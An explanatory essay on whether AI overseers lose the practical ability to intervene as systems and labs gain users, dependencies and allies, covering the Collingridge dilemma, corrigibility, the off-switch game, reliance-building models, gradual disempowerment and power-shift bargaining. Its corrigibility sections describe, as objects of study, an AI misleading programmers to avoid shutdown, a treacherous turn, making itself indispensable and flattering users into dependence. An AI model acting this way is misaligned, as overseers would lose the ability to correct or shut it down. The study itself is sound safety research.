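# Do overseers of AI lose the chance to intervene as AI systems and labs gain users, integrations and defenders?

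## The claim that the time to intervene runs out

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking AI systems and the companies that develop them, called AI labs, and correcting or stopping them when something goes wrong. An overseer is whoever has the authority to do this, whether a user, a developer, a company's board, a regulator, a court or a government. An intervention is any act that corrects, restricts, withdraws or stops an AI system or lab, from a software fix to a ban.

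One worry about AI oversight is that intervening becomes harder over time. A new AI system has few users, and its developer can withdraw it with little disruption. A few years later, other companies have built products on it, staff have forgotten how to work without it, and some users would protest at losing it. The developer can still withdraw the system, and a regulator may still be able to order the withdrawal, but the decision now hurts more people and meets more resistance. The intervention window is the period in which an intervention is still feasible and the overseer will accept the harm and resistance it causes. This window can close while the overseer still has all its powers.

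If the chance to intervene does run out in this way, an overseer with weak evidence of danger can either act now and risk a false alarm (intervening against something that would not have caused the feared harm) or wait for better evidence and risk finding that intervention is no longer practical.

The worry rests on three claims:

1. As an AI system or a lab spreads, more people and organisations come to rely on it or to defend it.
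2. This growth raises the cost of intervening.
3. Evidence of danger arrives too late to make up for the higher cost.

Growth is the easiest of these to document, at least roughly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. The number of users is a poor measure of reliance, though, because someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email once a week would barely notice its absence.

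An AI system can gain many users and still be easy to withdraw. Withdrawing one with a hundred million users would cause little disruption if a rival did the same job and people could switch in an afternoon.

Strong evidence of serious harm can justify a very disruptive intervention, so evidence arrives too late only if the disruption from intervening has grown faster than the case for acting. Evidence that arrives in year five is still in time if stopping the system would be about as disruptive then as in year one.

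### The Collingridge dilemma

This worry predates modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out its general form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs the argument. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology to prevent them. Early in a technology's life, people can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so (the information problem). Later they know enough, but by then, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow" (the power problem).

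Collingridge's own example was the car. By his account, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. By the time he wrote, everyone could see the harms, but the car was very hard to change.

The record of the period fits him fairly well. Members of the British Parliament did debate strong controls on cars in 1908. On 20 July, one member asked the government to warn manufacturers that it would soon refuse to register any car capable of more than twenty miles an hour (Hansard, 1908). But the main complaint at the time was dust. Nine days later, a speaker in the House of Lords urged Parliament to address itself "very strenuously" to the dust nuisance (Hansard, 1908). So Parliament was discussing a drastic control, but with a different harm in mind from the ones that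 later mattered.

The choice of engine had also been open not long before. Nic Raghnaill (2014), in *Locked into the car*, gives American sales for 1899: 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and only 936 petrol cars. By 1914 an electric car cost $2,950 on average and a Ford town car $440, and petrol had won. Roads, repair shops, filling stations and fuel distribution then developed around petrol cars. Price and performance explain much of petrol's early success, and entrenchment (a position that has become hard to reverse because others have adapted to it or benefit from it) later added to that advantage.

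Collingridge argued that technologies become hard to change mainly because they are interdependent, so changing one mature technology means changing many others. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, recover other reasons from his work that later writers mostly neglect. Competition between firms or countries narrows the options, because everyone races to improve the same design. Experts with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. Large scale makes mistakes slow and expensive to correct, especially where a technology needs long lead times, heavy capital and specialised infrastructure. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds that users build social practices around a technology and then resist changes to it.

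*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, offers the best counter-evidence to the dilemma. It accepts that constituencies gather around a technology and obstruct control, but finds that control often catches up anyway. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators made them clean up. Advocates of control tend to lose early disputes, but the harm grows with the industry, which makes the argument for control easier to win, while engineers show that the remedy is affordable. Growth therefore doesn't always protect the overseen party, even in the case of cars, which Collingridge himself used as an example.

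According to the article, however, catching up works only if the damage in the meantime is gradual and reversible. The article also lists kinds of risk that societies have handled badly, including those from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI looks much like that. But the article attributes nuclear power's good safety record partly to the small number of facilities and the technical competence of their operators, and the most advanced AI also comes from a small number of companies. The historical record therefore doesn't clearly show whether to expect societies to handle AI well or badly.

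Croy instead objects that the dilemma offers a false choice between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, because prediction improves by degrees. The electric car was in some sense a new technology in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge himself did not think the dilemma hopeless. His remedy was to favour technologies whose mistakes people can find and correct cheaply.

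### Late evidence about AI

There is some reason to think that evidence about AI comes late. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that many risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

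Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's position an "evidence dilemma". In Collingridge's earlier account, acting early is easy, but nobody knows what to do. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench an ineffective intervention, since rules also gain defenders and people who depend on them.

Evidence also arrives late partly because of how people act. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A few experts dominated the field, and the error survived. Rivalry between states may have a similar effect today. Shen, in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that governments competing over AI judge its risks by strategic interest and learn less from one another's regulation. Shen makes a legal argument and does not measure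 the effect, but if the argument is right, better institutions could produce some of the evidence sooner.

### What an overseer may do and what it can do

Overseers can keep the right to intervene (formal authority) while their capacity to use that right and live with the result (practical ability) declines unnoticed. Formal authority already exists somewhere for much of what AI does. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that AI mostly transforms activities that fall within traditional jurisdictions, unlike space travel or the early internet.

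Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that reads scans and moves urgent cases to the front of the queue. In the first month, managers can switch it off and the radiologists can carry on as before. Five years later, the hospital has cut its night staff, and the younger doctors have never sorted a queue by hand. The hospital can still cancel the contract at thirty days' notice, but patients would suffer if it did.

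Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe in general terms how an organisation can keep legal authority and physical access while intervention grows harder because it has no workable alternative. They list six factors that affect the capacity to intervene: whether an overseer can locate the harmful process, observe it, exercise effective authority over it and isolate its parts, how far important functions rely on the system, and whether an independent fallback exists. Legal power covers at most one of these. Sienicki and Sienicki do not measure any of the six, and they stress that organisations can avoid losing the ability to intervene if they keep human expertise and test their fallbacks.

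The hospital has a dependency, which is a function that would be lost or degraded if the overseen party were gone, whether or not anyone defends that party. The doctors may even loathe the tool. An ally is a person, group or other AI system that acts to protect the overseen party from intervention. For example, customers who petition a company to keep a chatbot it plans to retire are allies. Most of them could do the same tasks with its replacement, but they prefer the current one.

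Dependencies and allies both make intervention harder, but in different ways. A dependency increases what the overseer and others would lose by stopping the system, not counting the harm that stopping it prevents. They would lose this even if nobody objected. Allies make the overseer less willing to act because they can withdraw votes or revenue, sue, or embarrass it. A hospital can reduce its dependency by training staff to work without the tool, but that training would not placate people petitioning to keep it. Dependencies and allies often go together, because a firm that has built its only product on a model has a strong reason to lobby for it.

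The claim can also be true of a lab but not of its models, or of a model but not of its lab. A lab that releases a new model every few months can retire the old one with little disruption, since the successor takes over its work. No single model becomes hard to remove, but with each replacement more of the economy may come to depend on the lab's products, making the lab harder for a government to restrain. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can stay in use even if a court closes the lab that released them. The same lab can also be both the overseer of its models and the party overseen by a regulator.

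### Preventive and preemptive action

An overseer who acts before any harm has occurred may be acting preventively or preemptively, terms that come from the study of war. Preventive action is taken because the other side will be stronger later, and preemptive action is taken because an attack is believed to be imminent. A regulator that limits a lab's expansion because it expects to be unable to do so in five years acts preventively. An engineer who cuts an AI agent's network access after seeing signs in its logs that it is about to break into another system acts preemptively.

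The claim that the chance to intervene runs out matters far more to the regulator's reasoning than to the engineer's. It also shows why the regulator's position is hard to defend in public. The engineer can point to the logs, but the regulator has to rely on two forecasts, that the lab will become dangerous and that the means of restraining it will be gone by then. If the first forecast is wrong, the intervention was a false alarm, and if the second is wrong, it could have waited.

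American lawyers use "preemption" in an unrelated sense, to mean federal law displacing state law, and the word often comes up in that sense in American debates on AI. In 2025, for example, Congress considered a proposal to ban or discourage state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate dropped on 1 July, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. If it had passed as a ban, the states would have lost the formal authority to act, regardless of their practical ability to do so.

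### What each kind of evidence can show

There is little direct evidence on this question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that, because the science of AI evaluation is immature, policymakers should look beyond harms already observed and also draw on modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison.

Sienicki and Sienicki discuss a formal model by Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) in which failures cascade between interdependent networks, making the coupled system more fragile than either network alone. This result follows from the model's assumptions. Whether it applies to a real power grid, or to hospitals that share an AI supplier, depends on who actually relies on what, and someone has to investigate that.

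Experiments can isolate a cause. A researcher can vary one thing, such as how much a group relies on a system, hold the rest fixed, and see whether people become slower to switch it off. But the results may not carry over to decisions where real money or lives are at stake. An AI model being tested may also behave differently when it detects the test.

Historical cases have real stakes, but they show what happened more often than why. Petrol cars had a price advantage, a growing road network and a powerful industry at the same time, and nobody can test what would have happened without one of them. Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to argue that early design and governance choices create lasting path dependencies. The history does show that some early choices lasted, but it is much harder to tell whether later overseers tried to change them and failed, or never had a strong enough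 reason to try.

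## Corrigibility and the rising cost of shutdown

Much of the research on stopping AI systems asks whether the system itself would resist. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its overseers. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the idea and listed what it requires at a minimum. A corrigible system must:

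1. tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive them;
3. tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least report the fault;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or builds new systems.

All four conditions concern the behaviour of the AI system being overseen. None of them limits how much a shutdown would harm everyone else, and that harm can grow even if the system meets all four.

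### Why a system might avoid shutdown

Suppose an AI system picks whichever action it expects to serve its goal best. For almost any goal, the system will do better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a machine told to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The system also has a reason to stop programmers from replacing its goal, because it would then do worse by the old one. This holds even if it knows that they meant to give it the new goal all along.

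An obvious way to get an AI system to accept shutdown is to reward it for shutting down when someone presses a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that the system then gains by preventing the press if the reward is too small and by causing it if the reward is too large.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose a system values finishing a task at 10 points and shutting down on request at 2, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The system expects 6 points. Misleading the programmers would cut the chance of a press to 10% but reduce the value of the task to 9 points. The system would then expect 8.3 points, so it does better by misleading them. If shutting down were worth 20 points, it would do better by alarming the programmers into pressing the button. Both outcomes must be worth the same for the system to have no reason to influence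 the programmers' decision.

Soares and colleagues examined ways to balance the two outcomes but found none that met all their requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress since then on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible, and Nayebi (2026) still uses the 2015 requirements as the definition of corrigibility.

The strength of the incentive to avoid shutdown in a real AI system is disputed. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, defends a version of the argument for this incentive but concedes that it gives only the incentive's direction, not its size. The incentive can also disappear if a system expects its overseers to catch mistakes it would otherwise make, because it then has a reason to keep them in charge. Researchers have begun testing how current models behave when they face shutdown, which should eventually settle some of the dispute.

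### Gaining users instead of resisting

A system with a reason to avoid shutdown could leave its off switch working but make people less likely to use it. Open resistance is easy to notice and would probably provoke the shutdown the system was trying to avoid. Clark lists four ways such a system could respond to people's power to override it: it could comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold that power, or remove them. The second and third discourage shutdown without disabling the switch, because others depend on an indispensable system and an influential one may have allies.

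A system could also pursue the goal its programmers intended until it is powerful enough to avoid correction, and then pursue its own, as Soares and colleagues describe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this change in behaviour a "treacherous turn".

Users could supply part of that power, since a developer will be reluctant to switch off a system that hospitals and banks depend on. The system would also gain a stronger bargaining position without having to resist anything.

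Overseers would find this strategy very hard to detect, because a useful system with no stake in its own survival would gain users and dependencies in the same way. Growing dependence on a system is therefore poor evidence that it is scheming, but it makes the system harder to stop either way.

Whether a corrigible system could follow this strategy depends on how strictly we read the definition. If the programmers' "ability" to shut the system down means only that the button works, a system may encourage people to depend on it and still count as corrigible. If it means practical ability, a corrigible system must avoid making its own shutdown disruptive. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer, which would presumably rule out flattery meant to keep the system running.

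Even the strict reading doesn't cover dependence that the system did nothing to encourage. The hospital that cut its night staff, for example, made that decision itself, without any manipulation by its AI tool.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach to corrigibility. They modelled a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but which is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. If the robot is off, the human gets 0. The robot has three options:

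- It can act at once, bypassing the human, who then gets U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives the human 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, and gets U, or switches the robot off, and gets 0.

The robot doesn't know U, but the human can judge it. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the human the larger of U and 0 in every case, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. If the robot doesn't wait, it has to choose between acting and switching off before it learns anything about U, and the best it can achieve is the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from deferring is:

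Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative, because choosing separately in each case is at least as good as making one choice for all of them. It is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot then has a reason to leave its switch alone, because the human will press it only if the action would do harm. Nobody has to reward the robot for shutting down, so nobody has to decide how large that reward should be.

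The result requires that the robot be uncertain about U and that the human judge well. A robot that is sure of U has nothing to learn by waiting, and if the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot does better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

They also work out the gain for a human who makes mistakes, assuming that the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

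Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions follow U closely. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. A robot that is confident (large |μ|, small σ²) and has a careless overseer will therefore do better by bypassing the overseer.

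Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain defers too often to be of much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that uncertainty remains necessary when the human is only partly rational, but leaves repeated play for later work. That is a large omission for the question of whether intervention gets harder over time, because the off-switch game is played only once and nobody has time to become dependent on the robot.

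### Adding a shutdown cost

In the original game, switching the robot off gives the human 0 however many people rely on it. One extra term changes this. Let D be the shutdown cost, meaning what the human and others lose by stopping the system, apart from the harm that stopping it prevents. Switching off now gives −D, so a rational human stops the robot only if U is below −D. The value of having a working switch becomes:

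E[max(U, −D)] − max(E[U], −D)

For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6, −4 with probability 0.3 and −20 with probability 0.1. Without a switch, the robot would act, and the human's expected payoff would be 6 − 1.2 − 2 = 2.8.

| Shutdown cost D | When the human stops the robot | Expected value with a switch | Value of the switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | U is −4 or −20 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
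| 5 | U is −20 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | Never | 2.8 | 0 |

When D is 5, the human accepts the loss of 4, because stopping the robot would lose 5. The human still stops the robot when U is −20, and loses 5 instead of 20. The switch becomes worthless once D reaches 20, the size of the largest possible harm, so when D is 25 the human lets even the worst outcome happen.

The robot is equally corrigible in all three cases. It proposes its action, waits, and would switch off immediately if the human told it to. But when D is 25, the human never gives that instruction. Shutting down a fully corrigible system can therefore become too disruptive, and making the system more corrigible wouldn't help.

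In this example the human also loses the ability to correct moderate harms well before severe ones, since D passes 4 long before 20. An overseer in this position might believe they were still in control because they would certainly act in a disaster, even though they had already stopped correcting ordinary faults.

When D is 25, the human isn't making a mistake by leaving the robot on, because shutting it down would lose 25 to avoid a loss of 20. If there was a mistake, people made it earlier by letting D grow, though even that could have been a good decision. Raising D from 0 to 25 lowers the human's expected value by 3.2, and relying on the robot might save more than that in wages. The tradeoff is much worse if one group saves the wages and another suffers the harm, or if nobody considered the loss of 3.2.

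A robot that aimed at the human's welfare would have no reason to raise D for its own sake, since the human's expected value falls as D rises. A system with some other goal could have a reason to, as could a company that profits when customers can't leave. Overseers can also lower D with the tested fallbacks that Sienicki and Sienicki recommend, which would make the switch more valuable without any change to the robot.

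### Systems that ask first and systems built to stop

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many rounds. At each step, an AI system chooses to act by itself ("play") or defer ("ask"), and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" the system or "oversee" it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the system asks and the human oversees. If the system plays, its action goes ahead even if the human is overseeing.

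Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent highly autonomous systems, where the drawbacks of forcing an intervention are too great or forcing one isn't feasible. Their model therefore starts roughly in the position the human reaches when D is 25, and safety depends on the system choosing to ask.

They prove that, under certain conditions, the human can't be worse off if the system benefits from acting more autonomously. The main condition is that one shared function tracks both sides' incentives. Whenever either side gains by changing its behaviour, the function rises by the same amount. They also assume that asking is a burden. They present these conditions as a specification for designers and don't claim that AI systems meet them naturally.

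In their main experiment, one 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI system and another played the human. The tasks involved risky uses of software tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Although the models learned separately, the first learned to ask and the second to oversee at the risky steps, and they mostly did neither elsewhere. Safety violations fell. This is encouraging evidence that a system can learn when to ask, but the experiment doesn't test the effect of a rising cost of shutdown, because the model playing the human had no customers or staff whom a shutdown would harm.

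Conitzer considers a design in which the AI system's main goal is to be shut down. The system runs in a weak sandbox (an isolated computing environment) inside a much stronger one, and the shutdown button is between the two. Designers make the inner sandbox weak enough that any system with dangerous capabilities could break out and press the button. A less capable system can't get out, so it pursues its second goal of doing useful work. If the design works, the system has no reason to resist shutdown, and the overseer doesn't have to notice the danger first.

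One of Conitzer's worries about this design is that the inner sandbox might hold for years while people come to rely on the system for many things, perhaps even for survival. If the system then found a way out and shut itself down, people would lose everything it did for them at once, at a time nobody chose. Returning to an older version might not help, because if the system had escaped by using a widely publicised discovery, older versions might now do the same. Conitzer therefore suggests building the exits from puzzles that a system will solve either immediately or never.

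The operators are another weak point because, after an unexpected shutdown, they might strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system, perhaps repeatedly. Conitzer raises a similar doubt about systems that let humans decide when to stop them, since people may prefer to keep enjoying the benefits. The more people would lose from a shutdown, the more tempted they would be to restart the system or to keep it running in the first place.

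### How reliance grows

The extended off-switch game takes D as given and doesn't explain why it would rise. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models part of the process, using one person and an AI system that can only give advice. Let ε be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. From one round to the next, it changes as follows:

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) ε(t) + η (1 − ε(t))

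Here δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η measures how strongly the system's messages build new reliance. Messages that flatter or encourage dependence have a high η. New reliance can come only from the part of the person's behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so η multiplies 1 − ε.

If η stays constant, reliance settles where the amount lost each round equals the amount gained, so δε = η(1 − ε). The long-run level is therefore:

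ε = η / (η + δ)

This level depends only on the ratio of η to δ. If η is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, for example, reliance grows slowly, but the person ends up following the advice two-thirds of the time. If regular practice without the system raised δ to 0.04, the long-run level would fall to one-third.

Oberman then asks when a system rewarded for users' approval would build reliance on purpose. A message that builds reliance is slightly less helpful, so it earns less approval now, but people who rely on the system question it less and rate it more highly later.

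In Oberman's worked example, such a message lowers approval by 0.1. If reliance starts at zero, the message also adds 0.01 to the system's reward in every later round of the session, and the system values each round at 95% of the one before. When the system sends the message in the first round of a 15-round session, the later gains total about 0.097, which is less than the initial loss. In a 16-round session they total about 0.102, which is more than the loss. The same system, with the same rewards, would therefore answer straightforwardly in the shorter session and build reliance in the longer one. A developer that tested it only in short conversations could easily miss the reliance-building behavior.

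Resetting the system's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, because the system never has time to benefit from it. An external cap on the system's influence limits how much control the person can lose in future, but the system may still have a reason to build reliance up to the cap. Both measures have a drawback, because memory and influence are also useful when the advice is good. Neither measure reverses the effects of advice the person has already followed or restores skills lost through lack of practice.

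Oberman calls the equation for reliance a deliberate caricature, and the threshold of 16 rounds comes from the numbers chosen for the example. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans. And someone who relies on a chatbot's advice might still lose little from its shutdown if they can switch to a competitor's chatbot the next day.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of society without any AI system scheming against them. They observe that economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without human work. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, for example, and spend much of it on things they want. Governments can't completely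 ignore the people they need as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

If AI systems take over most of this work, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Competition drives the change, because a company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials or soldiers may fall behind its rivals.

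Some of the dependence could even develop before the technology arrives. People have less reason to learn a skill if they expect AI to replace it soon, and employers have less reason to train them. An overseer could then no longer have skilled people to fall back on if it shut the AI down.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people who noticed the problem might fail to stop it. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which helps them profit more. Remedies can create new dependence. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people now depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes.

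Every AI system in this account could be corrigible, because each one does what its operator asks. The overseers here are citizens and their governments, and they lose influence over the operators. Making individual systems more obedient wouldn't restore that influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in this account all push in the same direction. Jedlička finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster with no serious opposition, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. People respond to what they believe a technology will do to them as well as to what it has done so far, so the fear of losing control could provoke resistance. Some people will become attached to AI systems, but others will resist because they feel their freedom is under threat. The process could therefore stall, split into different paths in different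 countries, or reverse.

This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable, and any forecast that leaves out opposition probably overstates how smoothly humans would lose control. But Jedlička doesn't show that the opposition would be strong enough or come in time. Both papers rely on theory and historical comparison, and neither measures how fast either process is moving.

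### Whether firms or models cultivate users

Today, companies gather the users of AI systems. They set the prices, sign the contracts, build the integrations and lobby politicians, and a language model doesn't decide whether a hospital uses it. This is an obvious objection to the idea that AI systems gather users to protect themselves.

The objection is largely right about the present, because none of the current pressures that Kulveit and colleagues give as examples requires a model with plans of its own. Their examples are companies that resist AI regulation to protect future profits, states that compete over AI, and people who want to reduce the stigma of close relationships with AI systems.

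If companies are the main cause, the most important overseer is the government, and it oversees the lab. A corrigible model doesn't help the government much, because the model obeys the lab, even when the lab uses it to make customers more dependent. A regulator that checked only whether models accept shutdown would also miss most of the growth in shutdown cost, which comes from contracts and staffing decisions.

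But companies don't choose everything their models do. Developers train models partly on users' ratings. If users give high ratings to replies that make them more reliant on the model, training may produce more of those replies even though nobody at the company asked for them. Users can also become attached to a model that its developer wants to retire, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues provide some evidence on users' ratings in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word.

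Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in separate user feedback data, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for these harms more positively than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply and helps to guide training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave higher scores to replies with greater potential for harm.

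Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models may have changed, or different kinds of people may have left feedback.

The ratings fit Oberman's assumption that reliance can earn a system more approval. Severe cases were rare, so Claude probably wasn't pushing most of its users towards dependence. But the researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, and dependence may take months to build. To measure it, someone would have to follow the same users for much longer and see how well they managed without the model.

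## Models of shifting power

The off-switch game is played only once, so the overseer never has to consider that the switch may be less effective later. Political scientists have studied how expected shifts in power affect decisions for decades, because countries sometimes start wars against rivals that are growing stronger. Their models explain why a party that expects to weaken may act early even though both sides would prefer a deal.

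### Why a weakening side may act early

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so if they agree on who would probably win, they should be able to divide what is in dispute accordingly and avoid the loss. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines why they sometimes can't. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger.

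A simplified version of his model has two years, with one unit of a benefit to divide in each. Each year the rising side proposes a split, and the weakening side accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight takes everything from then on. The weakening side would win with probability p₁ this year and p₂ next year, and it loses c units of benefit by fighting in either year, even if it wins.

Next year, the weakening side could get p₂ − c by fighting, so the rising side will offer exactly that and keep the rest. This year, the rising side can offer at most the whole unit. The weakening side therefore gets at most 1 + p₂ − c by waiting, and it expects 2p₁ − c if it fights now. The cost c cancels out, so the weakening side fights now if:

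2p₁ > 1 + p₂

Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each of two years, and the winner of a fight takes everything from then on. One side's chance of winning falls from 0.9 this year to 0.3 next year, and each side loses 0.1 if they fight. Fighting now is worth 1.7 to the weakening side and waiting is worth at most 1.2, so it fights. The rising side then expects only 0.1. Both would prefer a deal that gave the weakening side 1.75 and the rising side 0.25. But the weakening side can receive at most 1 this year, so the rising side would have to hand over at least 0.75 next year, when it could avoid a fight by offering 0.2. The weakening side knows this and doesn't believe the rising side would keep the deal.

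If the chance of winning falls only to 0.85, waiting is worth up to 1.75, which is more than 1.7. The rising side can then keep the peace by offering at least 0.95 of this year's unit.

In an AI version of this model, the weakening side is a regulator, the rising side is an AI lab, and the benefit is control over what the lab's systems do. The regulator fights by trying to impose a restriction, and wins if the restriction holds. The lab's allies can reduce the regulator's chance of winning, for example by funding a court challenge.

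Dependence on the lab can weaken the regulator as much as a fall in its chance of winning. Suppose that chance is 0.9 in both years, but the harm from intervening rises from 0.1 to 0.7 because hospitals and banks now rely on the lab. Next year the regulator's threat to intervene is worth 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, the same as when its chance of winning fell to 0.3. It therefore has the same reason to act now, even though it would very likely still win next year.

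Fearon stresses that the weakening side fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. This fear can lead it to fight now even if both sides understand each other's strength and motives perfectly. The weakening side also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position wouldn't decline, and it would have no reason to fight now. A regulator might try to bind itself with a law that automatically restricts a lab on a set date, but legislators could still repeal the law when the date arrived.

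*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict. If power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, no credible offer is large enough and the weakening side fights. The bargaining surplus is the difference between what there is to divide and what the two sides could secure by fighting.

In one version of the model, both sides are very patient and a fight permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits. The weakening side fights if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d), so a smaller expected loss of power justifies acting early when fighting destroys less. The fall must exceed 25 percentage points if fighting destroys a fifth of the benefits, but only about 5 points if it destroys a twentieth.

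These models were built for countries, which have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. A government that oversees a lab can use the courts to hold the lab to the terms of its licence. But Powell's argument also covers domestic politics, where one legislature can't bind the next. A lab with many users could comply with every term of its licence and still lobby the next government to weaken those terms.

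The models also assume that both sides know how fast power is shifting, which a real overseer would have to estimate.

### Losing control gradually

Sudden shifts in power are more likely to start a fight than gradual ones. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two countries bargaining over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small gain changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the countries never fight. One side demands a little territory at a time, and each demand is just small enough that the other would rather give way.

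If territory has only a small effect on military strength, the two countries eventually settle into a stable division. If the effect is large, the country that starts out weaker can lose nearly everything without ever fighting.

An overseer could lose control in a similar way. Each new integration or exemption from a rule might be too minor to justify a confrontation. There might never be a moment when intervening was clearly the better choice, even in hindsight.

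The comparison is imperfect because an overseer usually starts out stronger than the lab or AI system, while the loser in Fearon's model usually starts out weaker. The overseer would lose power mainly because the lab or AI system grew through better technology or other causes, and less because the overseer made concessions.

### A ruler who outgrows his backers

The political scientist Milan Svolik studied a closer parallel in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009). In his model, a dictator governs with the support of backers, such as generals and party leaders, who can remove him in a coup. The dictator is tempted to take more power at their expense. Each success strengthens him and makes a later coup less likely to work.

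The backers can't see these steps clearly because much of what a dictator does is secret. They may miss a real power grab if they wait for clear evidence, or stage a coup against a ruler who has taken nothing if they act on weak signs. The threat of a coup restrains him while it has a reasonable chance of success. Once that chance is so low that he no longer believes they would try, he becomes what Svolik calls an established dictator.

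Svolik also collected data on how dictators lose office. Among 303 postwar dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means, insiders removed 205, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. These figures leave out dictators who died naturally in office or left under constitutional rules, so they don't measure a dictator's chance of falling to a coup.

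He found that a coup became less likely the longer a dictator had been in office, as the model predicts. But this pattern could have another explanation. Some dictators may be strong from the start, and the weak ones may fall early, so that those who remain after ten years were always hard to remove. In the data, insiders also often do act in time.

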